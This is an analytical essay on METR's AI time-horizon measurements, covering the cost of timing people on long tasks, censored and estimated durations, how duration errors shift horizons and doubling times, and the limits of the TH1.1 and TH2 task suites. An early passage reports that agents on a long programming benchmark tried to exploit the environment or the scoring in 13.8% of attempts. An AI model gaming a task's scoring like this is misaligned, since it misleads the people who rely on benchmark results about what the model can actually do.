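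Researchers can also lose the money if they later find a fault in the task. Between TH1 and TH1.1, METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks and removed 15 others. Usually the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or an agent could easily get a high score without doing the intended work. If a task changes enough, people's times on the old version no longer apply. At the same pay, replacing six attempts costs $600 for a one-hour task and $24,000 for a forty-hour task.

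Long tasks may need many such repairs. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of 20 very long programming tasks, agents tried to exploit the environment or the scoring in 13.8% of attempts, even though the tasks had been reviewed to prevent this. It therefore makes sense to have AI agents look for loopholes in a long task before paying people to do it.

### What METR's baselines took

Kwa and colleagues used over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours for the 2025 paper. Of these, 249 were attempts at tasks that take less than a minute, so the other 558 took nearly all the hours, at about 4.5 hours each. Those 558 baselines produced durations for 82 tasks. Timing the 20 forty-hour tasks in the example would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice as many, and would produce about a quarter as many durations.

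People succeeded in 286 of about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, or 62%. Kwa and colleagues also report the same 286 successes out of 558 attempts, or 51%, but that total includes RE-Bench, where people had no set score to reach. People succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at tasks of less than a minute, but their success rate was often below 50% on the longer tasks, so 62% would be too optimistic for anyone planning to time tasks of several days.

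METR's payment scheme, which made it profitable to abandon a hard task early, probably explains part of the low success rate. Suppose a baseliner can earn a $400 bonus for an eight-hour task with a 30% chance of success, or a $100 bonus for a one-hour task with an 80% chance. (These figures are invented.) The expected bonus is

0.30 × $400 / 8 = $15 per hour for the long task

0.80 × $100 / 1 = $80 per hour for the short task.

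A baseliner who realises this early in a long task does best to submit a quick guess and move on. METR could remove this incentive by paying only by the hour, but baseliners would then have no financial reason to work fast.

Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the baseliners themselves, using the same method as for AI models. It was only about 1.5 hours, though one might expect about eight because METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task. The researchers think this figure is artificially low because many baseliners gave up for reasons related to the payment scheme.

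The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses these human success rates to look for the task length at which an AI model stops doing better than people. Claude Opus 4.5 had basically caught up with the people in METR's existing baselines. But if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, they would start to do better than the model at a task length of about 36 minutes. Because the result depends so much on people's motivation, it is weak evidence about whether the model is better than a programmer who is really trying.

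### What a failed attempt shows

An attempt that ends without success is censored, because it shows only a lower limit on the time needed. Suppose a programmer works steadily on a task for ten hours and stops without finishing. The attempt shows that they needed more than ten hours, but not whether they would have finished after 11, after 100, or never. It also doesn't show that the task takes most people more than ten hours, since a faster programmer might finish in three. If the programmer had stopped trying after two of those hours, the attempt would show only that they needed more than two.

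Leaving out failed attempts makes long tasks look shorter, because slow people are more likely to run out of time or patience. The table shows how large this effect can be if everyone would eventually succeed but has to stop after eight hours. In this example, people's times on a task are log-normal and typically differ from the median by a factor of 2.3, the spread that ErnestScribbler found in METR's data.

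| Median time if everyone finished | Share who finish within 8 hours | Geometric mean of the successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 95% | 1.8 hours |
| 4 hours | 80% | 3.0 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.1 hours |
| 16 hours | 20% | 5.0 hours |
| 32 hours | 5% | 5.7 hours |

The 32-hour task is four times as long as the 8-hour task but looks only 1.4 times as long. The effect is probably smaller in METR's data, since many people failed for reasons other than running out of time.

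A time limit doesn't save money on long tasks either. With only 5% of people finishing the 32-hour task within eight hours, getting three successes would take about 62 attempts and nearly 500 hours of work, while letting three people work until they finished would take about 136 hours on average. The duration measured from the time-limited successes would also be far too short.

Failed attempts can improve an estimate if the calculation treats them as lower limits on the time needed. The best estimate is the duration that makes all the observed attempts together most likely. For someone who finished after three hours, the calculation uses the chance of finishing at about that time, and for someone who stopped after ten hours, it uses the chance of needing more than ten. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis takes failed attempts into account, which makes the AI models' horizons longer.

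This correction works only if people's reasons for stopping are unrelated to how much work they have left. If they quit because they see the task will take days, even the corrected duration will be too short. Counting people who quit because they don't know the field could make the duration too long, since it is supposed to describe a competent person. A short note from each baseliner about why they stopped would help researchers decide which failures to count.

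METR may also have matched stronger baseliners with harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility and has asked METR for the data to test it.

### How many of METR's long tasks have measured times

Only 5 of the 31 long tasks in TH1.1 (16%) have measured human times, compared with 6 of 14 (43%) in TH1. METR's announcement doesn't explain why the number of long tasks with measured times fell from 6 to 5.

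Even those five or six tasks may not have been timed to completion. They could be the RE-Bench tasks, whose eight hours are only a time limit. If so, METR had no measured completion times for any of the long tasks in TH1. This is plausible because RE-Bench has six tasks by one of Kwa and colleagues' counts and seven by another, but METR's announcement doesn't list the measured tasks.

METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks, but the figure of about 30 hours that Lee reports for the hardest ones is probably an estimate, since METR paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task. One of these hardest tasks is to fix the program that steers a four-wheeled robot along a curved path when its wheels slip. Lee writes that METR hired programmers and timed them instead of just guessing how long its tasks take, which can easily give the impression that the 30 hours were measured too.

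Timing the other 26 long tasks in TH1.1 would cost about $250,000, assuming an average length of 16 hours and the same pay, success rate and number of successes as in the first example. This is a lot for a non-profit, but about half the cost of timing the 20 forty-hour tasks.

### Timed work of a day or more elsewhere

The longest timed attempts come from *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers. Eight people who had or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning made three independent attempts at each of four papers. The table compares this study with the two METR studies in which people worked for a full day.

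| Study | People | Time per attempt | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (2024) | 61 experts, 71 attempts at seven tasks | 8 hours | None set in advance; people aimed for the best score |
| *PaperBench* | 8 people, 12 attempts at four papers | Up to 48 hours, including unattended experiments | None; graders scored how much of the paper people had reproduced |
| METR's pilot (November 2026) | People using one of two AI models, all on one task | 8 hours of active work | None; people made a script run as fast as they could |

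All three studies fixed the time and measured how far people got, so none of them gives a task duration. *PaperBench* comes closest. It saved and graded each person's work at several points, so one could choose a score and look up when people reached it. But the score would have to be fairly low, because on three of the papers, the best of three attempts at each averaged about 41% after 48 hours.

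The *PaperBench* results also show why long attempts are worth running. OpenAI's o1 was ahead of the human participants at first, and they overtook it only after 24 hours. People's scores rose slowly in the first few hours, perhaps because they were still reading the paper. If the comparison had stopped after one working day, researchers would have concluded that the model was better at this work.

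*PaperBench*'s hours aren't quite comparable with METR's. Participants recorded their hours on a timesheet and included time when their computer ran experiments unattended, such as overnight. Someone who worked for six hours and then left an experiment running for ten would record 16 hours. METR's pilot counts only active human time, so the same work would presumably count as six.

Newer benchmarks contain much longer tasks, but their durations are estimates. *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of biological data analysis, lists two examples in its review of earlier work. The 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* have estimates of 40 to 400 expert hours, and the 129 problems in GeneBench-Pro, a genomics benchmark, have estimates of 10 to 40 hours. With the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 126 and 20 hours, and the same assumptions as before, timing people would cost roughly

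20 × 6 × 126 × $100 ≈ $1.5 million for *SWE-Marathon*

129 × 6 × 20 × $100 ≈ $1.5 million for GeneBench-Pro.

Every task in *SWE-Marathon* comes with a solution written by a person. If the writers of such solutions logged their hours, a benchmark might get one recorded time per task at almost no extra cost. If the writers had also designed the tasks, their times would understate how long a newcomer would need, but they would still be useful as a check on the estimates.

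### Obstacles that money doesn't remove

Suitable experts are hard to find, even for high pay. A person can't do the same task twice, because they would remember the solution, so six attempts require six different people. The robot task would need six programmers who understand control systems and have most of a week free. The 20 forty-hour tasks in the example would need 120 person-weeks. Lee suspects that METR would struggle to find experienced programmers for tasks of several weeks, because many would have to quit their jobs. People who can easily take a month off may also be faster or slower than those who can't.

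Researchers can raise the success rate by matching people to tasks they already know how to do. *PaperBench*, for example, assigned participants to the papers they felt most confident about reproducing. But this matching also makes the recorded times closer to those of a specialist than to those of a competent person who is new to the problem.

Interruptions also make long tasks harder to time. METR can check the recording of an eight-hour attempt for breaks, but someone with a job might spread a forty-hour task over two months of evenings and spend part of each session remembering what they did in the last one. They may also solve a difficult part while on a walk, which no timer records. The same task could therefore have quite different measured durations depending on whether people do it in one week or over two months.

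Long tasks are also harder to grade. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that project maintainers would reject about half of recent AI agents' SWE-bench Verified solutions that had passed the automated tests. If graders also rejected half of people's apparently successful attempts, the success rate in the first example would fall from 50% to 25%, and the cost would double to $960,000. Researchers could avoid some of this increase by letting people correct rejected work and adding the extra hours to their time. But a grader would then have to be available whenever someone submitted work, and reviewing a week-long task takes far longer than the few minutes METR's maintainers spent on each small repair.

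### People who no longer work without AI

AI tools have made it harder to time unaided work of any length. In August 2025, METR began repeating its trial with open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

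Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut the rate from $150 to $50 an hour, and Becker and colleagues think this also affected who took part. Paying more might bring some developers back, but a forty-hour baseline without AI is a much bigger commitment than the earlier jobs of about two hours. The developers most willing to accept may be those who benefit least from AI, and they may not be typical of skilled programmers in other ways.

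Researchers could let baseliners use AI, as RE-Bench did, but then it is less clear whose time the study measures. If a programmer hands a forty-hour task to an agent and checks the result two hours later, the recorded two hours depend mainly on how good the agent is. A researcher who uses that time to rate another agent is partly comparing two AI systems. Some developers also run several agents at once, and Becker and colleagues consider the times recorded for these developers unreliable. If someone supervises agents on three tasks for an hour, a researcher could count 20 minutes for each task or a full hour for each.

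*We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes studies that time people working with AI. In one example, people would build a basic JavaScript interpreter with the latest coding agent, a task the author estimates would take a person 80 hours without AI. Timing 50 tasks that each take an hour with AI would cost about $10,000 for every new model, or roughly $200 an hour. This would show how much faster people get as the models improve, but the 80 hours would still be an estimate. Checking such estimates with a single unaided attempt at each of 50 similar tasks would cost about $800,000 at the same rate.

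METR's pilot of November 2026 also timed people working with AI, but it avoided several other obstacles. It used a single task, so METR needed people with only one kind of expertise. A computer can measure how fast a script runs, so the result was much easier to grade than a new piece of software. The pilot's eight hours of active time is about as much as someone can do without taking a week off from a job. Attempts in RE-Bench two years earlier were the same length, although METR's suite now includes tasks with much longer estimated durations.

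## What does an error in the durations do to a time horizon?

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so most long durations will probably remain estimates, and some will be wrong. An error can make every model's horizon wrong without changing the doubling time, or it can barely affect most models' horizons and still change the apparent rate of progress.

### Every duration off by the same factor

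If every task really takes k times as long as its listed duration, then every horizon is too low by the same factor k. In METR's formula, an agent's chance of success depends only on log h − log t, where h is the agent's horizon and t is the task's duration. Correcting the durations adds log k to every log t, and adding log k to each agent's log h keeps the predictions the same.

The doubling time doesn't change. If one model has a horizon of 1 hour and a model released a year later has 4 hours, multiplying both by ten gives 10 and 40 hours, which is still two doublings in a year. Only the dates move. If the horizon doubles every D months, models reach any given horizon

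log₂(k) × D months

earlier than the listed durations suggest. For k = 10, log₂(10) is about 3.32. Kwa and colleagues' long-run doubling time was about 7 months, and the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues gives 3.6 months. The shift is then

3.32 × 7 ≈ 23 months

3.32 × 3.6 ≈ 12 months.

If the listed durations are ten times too high, the dates move later by the same amounts. For example, Kwa and colleagues' central forecast for a horizon of one working month would move from mid-2029 to mid-2031. An error shared by all the durations shifts forecast dates less when the trend is faster. But someone who wants to know whether today's best model can do a particular week-long job needs the horizon itself, which is still off by a factor of ten.

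Some of METR's choices about baselines change all the durations by roughly the same factor. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that using the arithmetic rather than the geometric mean of people's times would raise the averages by about 25%. That is about a third of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at the slower rate and just over one month at the faster rate.

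If lack of context multiplies every duration by the same factor, it changes the time horizons but not their doubling time. If it instead adds a fixed amount of time to each task, insiders' estimates are proportionally furthest off for short tasks, and the doubling time changes too.

### Errors that grow or shrink with length

A simple way to describe such an error is to suppose that a task with a true duration t gets the estimate

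t̂ = c·t^γ.

If γ is 1, every duration is off by the same factor c. If γ is below 1, the estimates squeeze the range of durations together, and if it is above 1, they stretch it. Taking logarithms gives log t = (log t̂ − log c) / γ. Putting this into METR's formula gives

β(log h − log t) = (β/γ)(log(c·h^γ) − log t̂).

The right-hand side has the same form as the original, with a slope of β/γ and a horizon of c·h^γ. A researcher who fits the curve to the estimates will therefore find an apparent horizon of c·h^γ. Each time the true horizon doubles, the apparent one grows by a factor of 2^γ, which is γ doublings, so

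apparent doubling time = true doubling time / γ.

For example, suppose γ is 0.8, the true doubling time is 4 months, and c is 1 with durations in hours, so that the estimates are right for one-hour tasks. A 32-hour task then gets an estimate of 32^0.8 = 16 hours. The true horizon of the best models takes five doublings, or 20 months, to grow from 1 hour to 32 hours. The estimated horizon grows from 1 hour to 16 hours in the same 20 months, which is four doublings, so the apparent doubling time is 5 months.

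A good fit isn't evidence that γ is 1, because the curve with the changed slope predicts exactly the same chance of success on every task as the curve fitted to the true durations.

METR argues that errors related to length wouldn't affect its doubling time much, because its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. Suppose the estimates are right for the shortest tasks and four times too high for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. Then

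γ = log(40,000) / log(10,000) ≈ 1.15,

and a doubling time of 7 months looks like 6.1. In a suite that spans only a factor of 30, the same fourfold error gives

γ = log(120) / log(30) ≈ 1.41,

and 7 months looks like 5. METR's argument works for its trend since 2019. It is weaker for a trend over the past year or two, in which the best models crossed a much smaller part of the range.

### The fast doubling time on SWE-bench Verified

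When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published results on SWE-bench Verified, they found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024. On METR's own tasks, the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days. If errors in the SWE-bench durations were the whole reason for the difference, γ would have to be

143 / 70 ≈ 2.

The estimates would then be so stretched that a fourfold increase in the estimate means only a doubling in the time people take.

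Kwa and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind. They found that annotators underestimated contractors' times most on the easiest issues. Weaker models solve mostly easy issues, so their horizons come out too low. Stronger models' horizons are closer to the truth, so the rise from weaker to stronger models looks too steep.

The few issues that METR timed are consistent with this. Between the two bins it checked, METR's values differ by a factor of 31 and the contractors' times by a factor of 4, which implies

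γ = log(31) / log(4) ≈ 2.5,

which would turn 70 days into about 173, even slower than on METR's own tasks. But four short repairs are too few to rely on. If the true average for the shortest bin were 6 minutes, the lower end of its confidence interval, γ would be about 1.1, and the corrected doubling time only 78 days. A γ of 2 also implies that contractors would need about 66 minutes for a typical issue in the bin from 15 minutes to an hour, instead of METR's 30. Nobody has timed contractors on those issues.

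Part of the stretching may come from METR rather than the annotators, because the growth in the horizon depends mostly on the distance between the values for the two shortest bins, 3.9 and 30 minutes. If METR had assumed that the shortest bin starts at five minutes instead of one, its value would be 8.7 minutes, and that distance would shrink by about 40% on a logarithmic scale. Leaving out the 45 longer issues, one can calculate the effect on the doubling time:

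70 × log(30 / 3.9) / log(30 / 8.7) ≈ 115 days.

A lower edge of half a minute would give about 60 days instead, so the 70-day figure is much less certain than it looks.

There are also explanations that don't involve wrong durations. Nguyen and Fithian found that among METR's own tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line to difficulty against the logarithm of human time. The curve is nearly flat in that range, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. If the same is true of SWE-bench Verified, where nine in ten issues have durations in that range, a small improvement in models would make the horizon grow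 very fast.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the durations are accurate. If tasks listed at 2 and 30 minutes actually took people about equally long, the curve would also be flat between those durations. Something similar happened on SWE-bench Verified, where the four short issues took contractors about as long as the value METR assigned to the next bin. METR timed people on most of its own short tasks, so bad estimates are less likely to explain the flat stretch in its suite.

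AI companies may also have improved faster on SWE-bench Verified than on other software work. A critic of METR's trend argues in Transformer, an AI news publication, that companies aggressively tune their models for benchmarks like this one. The models had probably also seen some of the projects' code in training. The number of models is also small. Kwa and colleagues have little confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it includes only seven frontier models, so the 143-day figure is uncertain too.

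METR's explanation is probably right about the direction of the error. How much of the difference it explains is less clear, because the choice of 3.9 minutes, the flat stretch and tuning for the benchmark could each account for a good part of it.

### Errors only in the long estimates

In METR's suites, most of the estimated durations are for long tasks. A hypothetical suite shows what happens if only those estimates are wrong. It has equal numbers of tasks that take 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes. Researchers have timed people on all but the longest tasks, which are estimated to take 34 hours but really take 17. The table shows the horizons they find for three agents with β = 0.6 (using logarithms to base 2) when they fit the curve to the agents' expected success rates.

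| Agent | True horizon | Horizon with the wrong estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | Less than 1% |
| Middle | 64 minutes | 69 minutes | +7% |
| New | 8.5 hours | 12.6 hours | +48% |

The old agent fails more than 99% of its attempts at the longest tasks. The curve predicts about that failure rate whether the tasks take 17 hours or 34, so the change in duration barely affects the old agent's fitted horizon. The new agent succeeds at about 35% of these tasks, and its fitted horizon goes up because the same success rate on longer tasks implies a longer horizon.

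This can make steady progress look like acceleration. If the true horizon doubled every 6 months throughout, the middle agent would have come out 24 months after the old one, and the new agent 18 months after that. With the wrong estimate, the doubling time appears to fall from about 5.9 months in the first period to 5.2 in the second. If the longest tasks instead took longer than estimated, the opposite error could hide a real acceleration.

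According to METR, its own Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a systematic error in their estimated durations could make the acceleration in 2025 look larger or smaller than it was. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

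One can work out how large the error would have to be to produce the last of these changes. Over the first 220 days of 2025, the two rates give

220 / 135 − 220 / 185 ≈ 0.44 doublings

of difference, and 2^0.44 is about 1.36. If the newest model's horizon in August was 36% too high and the horizons at the start of the year were right, progress had not sped up since 2024.

An error that large seems unlikely for models from mid-2025. METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions tested what happens if no task counts as longer than eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and those of older models fell less. Even 15% is only about half the change needed, and the horizons of early-2026 models depend more on long tasks than those of mid-2025 models did. But the test lowers a 20-hour estimate only to eight hours even if the task really takes three, and it leaves a six-hour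 estimate unchanged even if the task really takes two.

A few long tasks can have a large effect on the newest horizons. When METR left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of TH1.1, the 50% horizon moved by 5–10% for most models, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR traced that drop almost entirely to RE-Bench, which has only five tasks in TH1.1 and on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor.

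TH1.1 has exactly five long tasks with measured human times, so these are very likely the same tasks, whose eight-hour durations are only time limits. An error in this part of the scale could therefore affect all 31 long tasks.

### Random errors in the durations

Random errors in the durations make the fitted curve flatter, even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common. Consider an agent with a true horizon of one hour and β = 0.6. Suppose half of the tasks with any listed duration actually take three times as long, and the other half take a third as long. The tasks listed at 15 minutes then take either 45 minutes or 5 minutes. The agent succeeds at 56% of the longer ones and 90% of the shorter ones, or 73% overall, compared with 77% if all of them took 15 minutes. The tasks listed at four hours take either 12 hours or 80 minutes, and the agent succeeds at 27% of them, compared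 with 23% if all of them took four hours.

The success rate therefore falls more slowly as the listed duration rises. In this example, the curve still passes 50% at one hour because the errors on either side balance. But the 80% time horizon, the duration at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, drops from 12 minutes to about 9.

Overestimates and underestimates do not balance out at the long end of the suite. A task is more likely to be listed among the longest if its duration is overestimated, so overestimates are unusually common there. Strong agents solve more of these tasks than the listed durations suggest they would. TH1.1 has no tasks over 30 hours that could pull the curve back down. The 50% horizons of the strongest models therefore come out too high.

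How much this matters depends on the size of the errors. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual baselines are within a factor of about 3 of the task's true duration, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The second figure comes from tasks that a researcher had estimated before anyone completed a baseline, and it is the most direct check there is on METR's estimates. Together, the figures imply that even one successful baseline is better evidence than an estimate, and that four baselines would usually reduce the error to a factor of less than 1.7. The estimates for tasks that nobody finished may be worse.

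METR can't remove unknown errors from its data, so it used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", to add more error and measure how the horizons change. It multiplied the durations by random factors, with larger factors for estimated tasks than for timed ones. It made 200 altered copies of the data at each level of added noise and recalculated the horizons. Then it extrapolated the relationship between noise and horizon back to the point where the original errors would also be gone.

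For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%. When METR instead fitted curves with the same slope for every model, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours and 51 minutes. The two methods' estimates differed by more than three hours before the correction, so their agreement afterward is some reason to take the lower figure seriously. But METR warns against relying on that figure much. Adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon, and METR can't rule out any correction from zero to 60% for the best models.

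The correction did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. Random errors can therefore bend the trend as overestimated long tasks do, by raising only the newest models' horizons. A 36% reduction is about 0.64 doublings, or 2.3 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling.

Kwa and colleagues also tested random errors by multiplying every duration by a random factor based on how much baseline times vary. According to METR's January note, this had little effect on their results. When they ran this test, the best model had a horizon of about two hours, far shorter than the longest tasks in the suite, so the finding is less reassuring for models with horizons of 12 hours or more.

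### Recalculating the trend with uncertain durations

The most recent check on the whole trend is ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, which replaced METR's exact durations with uncertain ones. The uncertainty reflects the small number of attempts per task and the failed attempts. For tasks nobody completed, it reflects how rough the estimate is. The table gives the main results, and its last column converts them to months at 3.6 months per doubling.

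| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons | Equivalent in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Treat human times as uncertain | Confidence intervals 14% wider | – |
| Shift durations by the typical difference between people | A factor of 2.3 up or down | 4.3 |
| Take failed attempts into account | 28–47% higher | 1.3 to 2.0 |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. This fits the earlier calculation for a common factor, because most of these changes raise or lower all the horizons by similar amounts. Counting failed attempts, for example, raises some horizons by 28% and others by 47%. Even if the oldest models were at one end of that range and the newest at the other, the difference would add only

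log₂(1.47 / 1.28) ≈ 0.2 doublings

over a trend that covers many doublings.

The result is good evidence that the long-run doubling time is about right, but weaker evidence about recent acceleration. Treating each estimate as possibly too high or too low is different from supposing that nearly all the estimates for long tasks are too high. An error shared by those estimates would mainly affect the time horizons of the last few models, as in the example with the 17-hour tasks.

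If METR gave harder tasks to stronger baseliners, its measured durations would make progress look slower than it is, and the reanalysis couldn't test for this bias. Suppose the durations of one-hour tasks are right, but the baseliners on 16-hour tasks were skilled enough to finish in eight hours. The measured durations then span three doublings instead of four, so γ is 0.75, and a true doubling time of 4 months appears to be 5.3 months.

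## How far can a time horizon be trusted beyond the timed tasks?

A forecast that AI agents will do a month of programming work by 2028 depends on three steps. First, someone gives each long task a duration, usually by estimating it. A researcher then fits a curve to an agent's results and finds the duration at which it crosses 50%, where the suite may have few tasks or none. Finally, a forecaster assumes the horizon will keep growing at a certain rate. Each step can fail even if the others are sound. Perfect timings don't help much if the longest task takes 30 hours and the agent can do 60-hour ones, and a perfect horizon for today's agent doesn't show how good next year's will be.

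### Horizons near the end of TH1.1

In TH1.1, the curve became a problem once agents could do most of the longest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind its original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its page of current figures that month, and in early March it corrected a mistake affecting its measurements. Two days after the correction, Cotra gave the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is about 12 times the lower, which equals about 13 months of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months.

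The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 failed too few of the long tasks. According to Cotra, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks with estimates above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To locate a horizon well, researchers also need tasks that the agent usually fails. With a slope of β = 0.6, as in the earlier examples, an agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 20% of tasks that take

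12 × 2^(ln 4 / 0.6) ≈ 60 hours.

The longest tasks in TH1.1 take about 30 hours, so most of the lower half of the curve lies beyond the suite.

METR's intervals come from refitting the curve to random resamples of the tasks. Opus 4.6 never solved five of Cotra's 19 tasks. If one draws random samples of 19 from that set, with repeats allowed, about one sample in eleven includes two or fewer unsolved tasks. The curve fitted to such a sample barely falls, and may not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. Samples with many unsolved tasks give a lower horizon, but the agent's successes on shorter tasks limit how low it can go. This is why the upper end of the interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is less than half the estimate.

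Running the agent more often on the same tasks adds little information. METR runs each agent six times per task, but Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases an agent either solved a task every time or failed it every time, compared with the roughly 60% they would expect if the runs were independent. Six attempts at each of 19 tasks therefore give much less information than single attempts at 114 different tasks.

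In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page of current figures and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with TH1.1. By the same calculation, the success rate of an agent with a 16-hour horizon would fall to 20% on tasks of about 80 hours. The 16-hour limit is on what the suite can measure, and agents may well be able to do longer tasks. Cotra mentions agents that had already written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months.

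### Fourteen tasks for a year of progress

The shortage of tasks had already affected shorter horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 forum post by shash42, pointed out that the best models' horizons that year had been between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Only six of those took two to four hours, and most of the six were cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the two-to-four-hour ones, and METR's curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. The post suggested that Anthropic may have deliberately avoided training the model on cybersecurity. If so, its horizon was low partly because most of the longer tasks were about cybersecurity.

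Claude Opus 4.5 had an even odder pattern, solving about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the four-to-sixteen-hour ones, according to a comment quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. METR's interval for the model's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said the suite had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit, and it didn't think the upper end reflected what the model could do.

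If the horizon depended only on these 14 tasks, solving one more of them would raise it by about 40%. One more success raises the success rate by 7 percentage points. Near the middle of a curve with β = 0.6, the success rate falls by about 15 points each time task duration doubles, so 7 points correspond to nearly half a doubling. The real effect is smaller because METR's curve also uses the shorter and longer tasks.

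The following month, METR published Thomas Kwa's note on the limits of time horizons, and people involved in the work also responded in the comments. A METR employee, speaking personally, argued that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the choice of curve, since other curves produce it too. A co-author of the 2025 paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks is among the main reasons to be careful with time horizons. Another commenter replaced the curve with local averages and found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The criticism is therefore a strong objection to close comparisons of individual models, but a much weaker one to the six-year trend.

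The post's other objection is that horizons could grow faster on METR's tasks than on other software work, because METR had published descriptions of the tasks and many were on subjects that AI companies were already training their models for, such as machine-learning engineering. This objection is harder to answer because no change to the curve would reveal the difference in growth.

The move to TH1.1 let METR check how much the horizons depend on the choice of tasks. METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values were generally within the old intervals. This is reassuring but not a demanding test, since the upper end of an interval like the one for Opus 4.5 is 11 times the lower end.

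### What TH2 changed

TH2 addresses the shortage of long tasks by adding tasks that would take people far longer to complete. Most of their durations are estimated. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The time horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

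If the 80% horizon is still four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, then with a 50% horizon of 40 hours (one working week), GPT-6 Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 7 to 10 hours, or roughly one working day.

The new figure fits the earlier ones reasonably well. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to a 40-hour week takes about 1.7 doublings, or six months at the current rate, so a week-long horizon would be expected by about August. But the two figures come from different suites, and most of the long tasks in both have estimated durations, so the agreement doesn't confirm that either number of hours is correct.

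Adding long tasks with estimated durations can also make a horizon look more certain than it is. Suppose an agent solves most of the tasks estimated at 10 hours, half of those at 40, and few of those at 160. METR's usual method treats these durations as exact, so with plenty of tasks on both sides of the 50% point, it would give a fairly narrow confidence interval around 40 hours. But if all the tasks estimated at 10 hours or more really take half that long, the true horizon is 20 hours, which could easily lie outside the interval.

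The update also tested work whose difficulty has little to do with its length. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that companies train models partly by rewarding successful attempts, which is much easier when a program can check the answer. Scoring an argument may take a person less than an hour, far less than the new week-long horizon. That horizon therefore applies to tasks with checkable results, but long research projects usually also require decisions nobody can check quickly, such as which question to pursue.

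Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in the title of their update that the relevant capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Their longer tasks can again distinguish between strong agents, but the result now depends more on estimated durations.

### Whether longer tasks keep getting harder

Even with perfect durations, a curve fitted to shorter tasks may not apply to longer ones. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on TH1.1 with the results of 26 AI models. They describe an agent's chance of success on a task as

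log-odds of success = α − βθ,

where α depends on the agent and θ is the task's difficulty. In METR's method, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible curve stays close to that line except in the nearly flat stretch between about 2 and 30 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian's method gives almost the same success curves as METR's for the strongest models, because these models' horizons are far above 30 minutes. The flat stretch matters here mainly because it shows that the relationship can change unexpectedly. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why tasks longer than those in TH1.1 should follow the same line.

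A change in the relationship between task duration and difficulty could greatly affect the trend. Suppose AI models improve by one unit of ability every 3.6 months, and each doubling of task duration adds one unit of difficulty up to 16 hours. The horizon then doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows what would happen beyond 16 hours if the models kept improving at the same rate.

| Difficulty added by each doubling above 16 hours | Doubling time of the horizon |
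|---|---|
| 0.5 units | 1.8 months |
| 1 unit | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 units | 5.4 months |

Someone looking only at the horizons would think progress was speeding up in the first case and slowing down in the last, although the models improved equally fast in all three.

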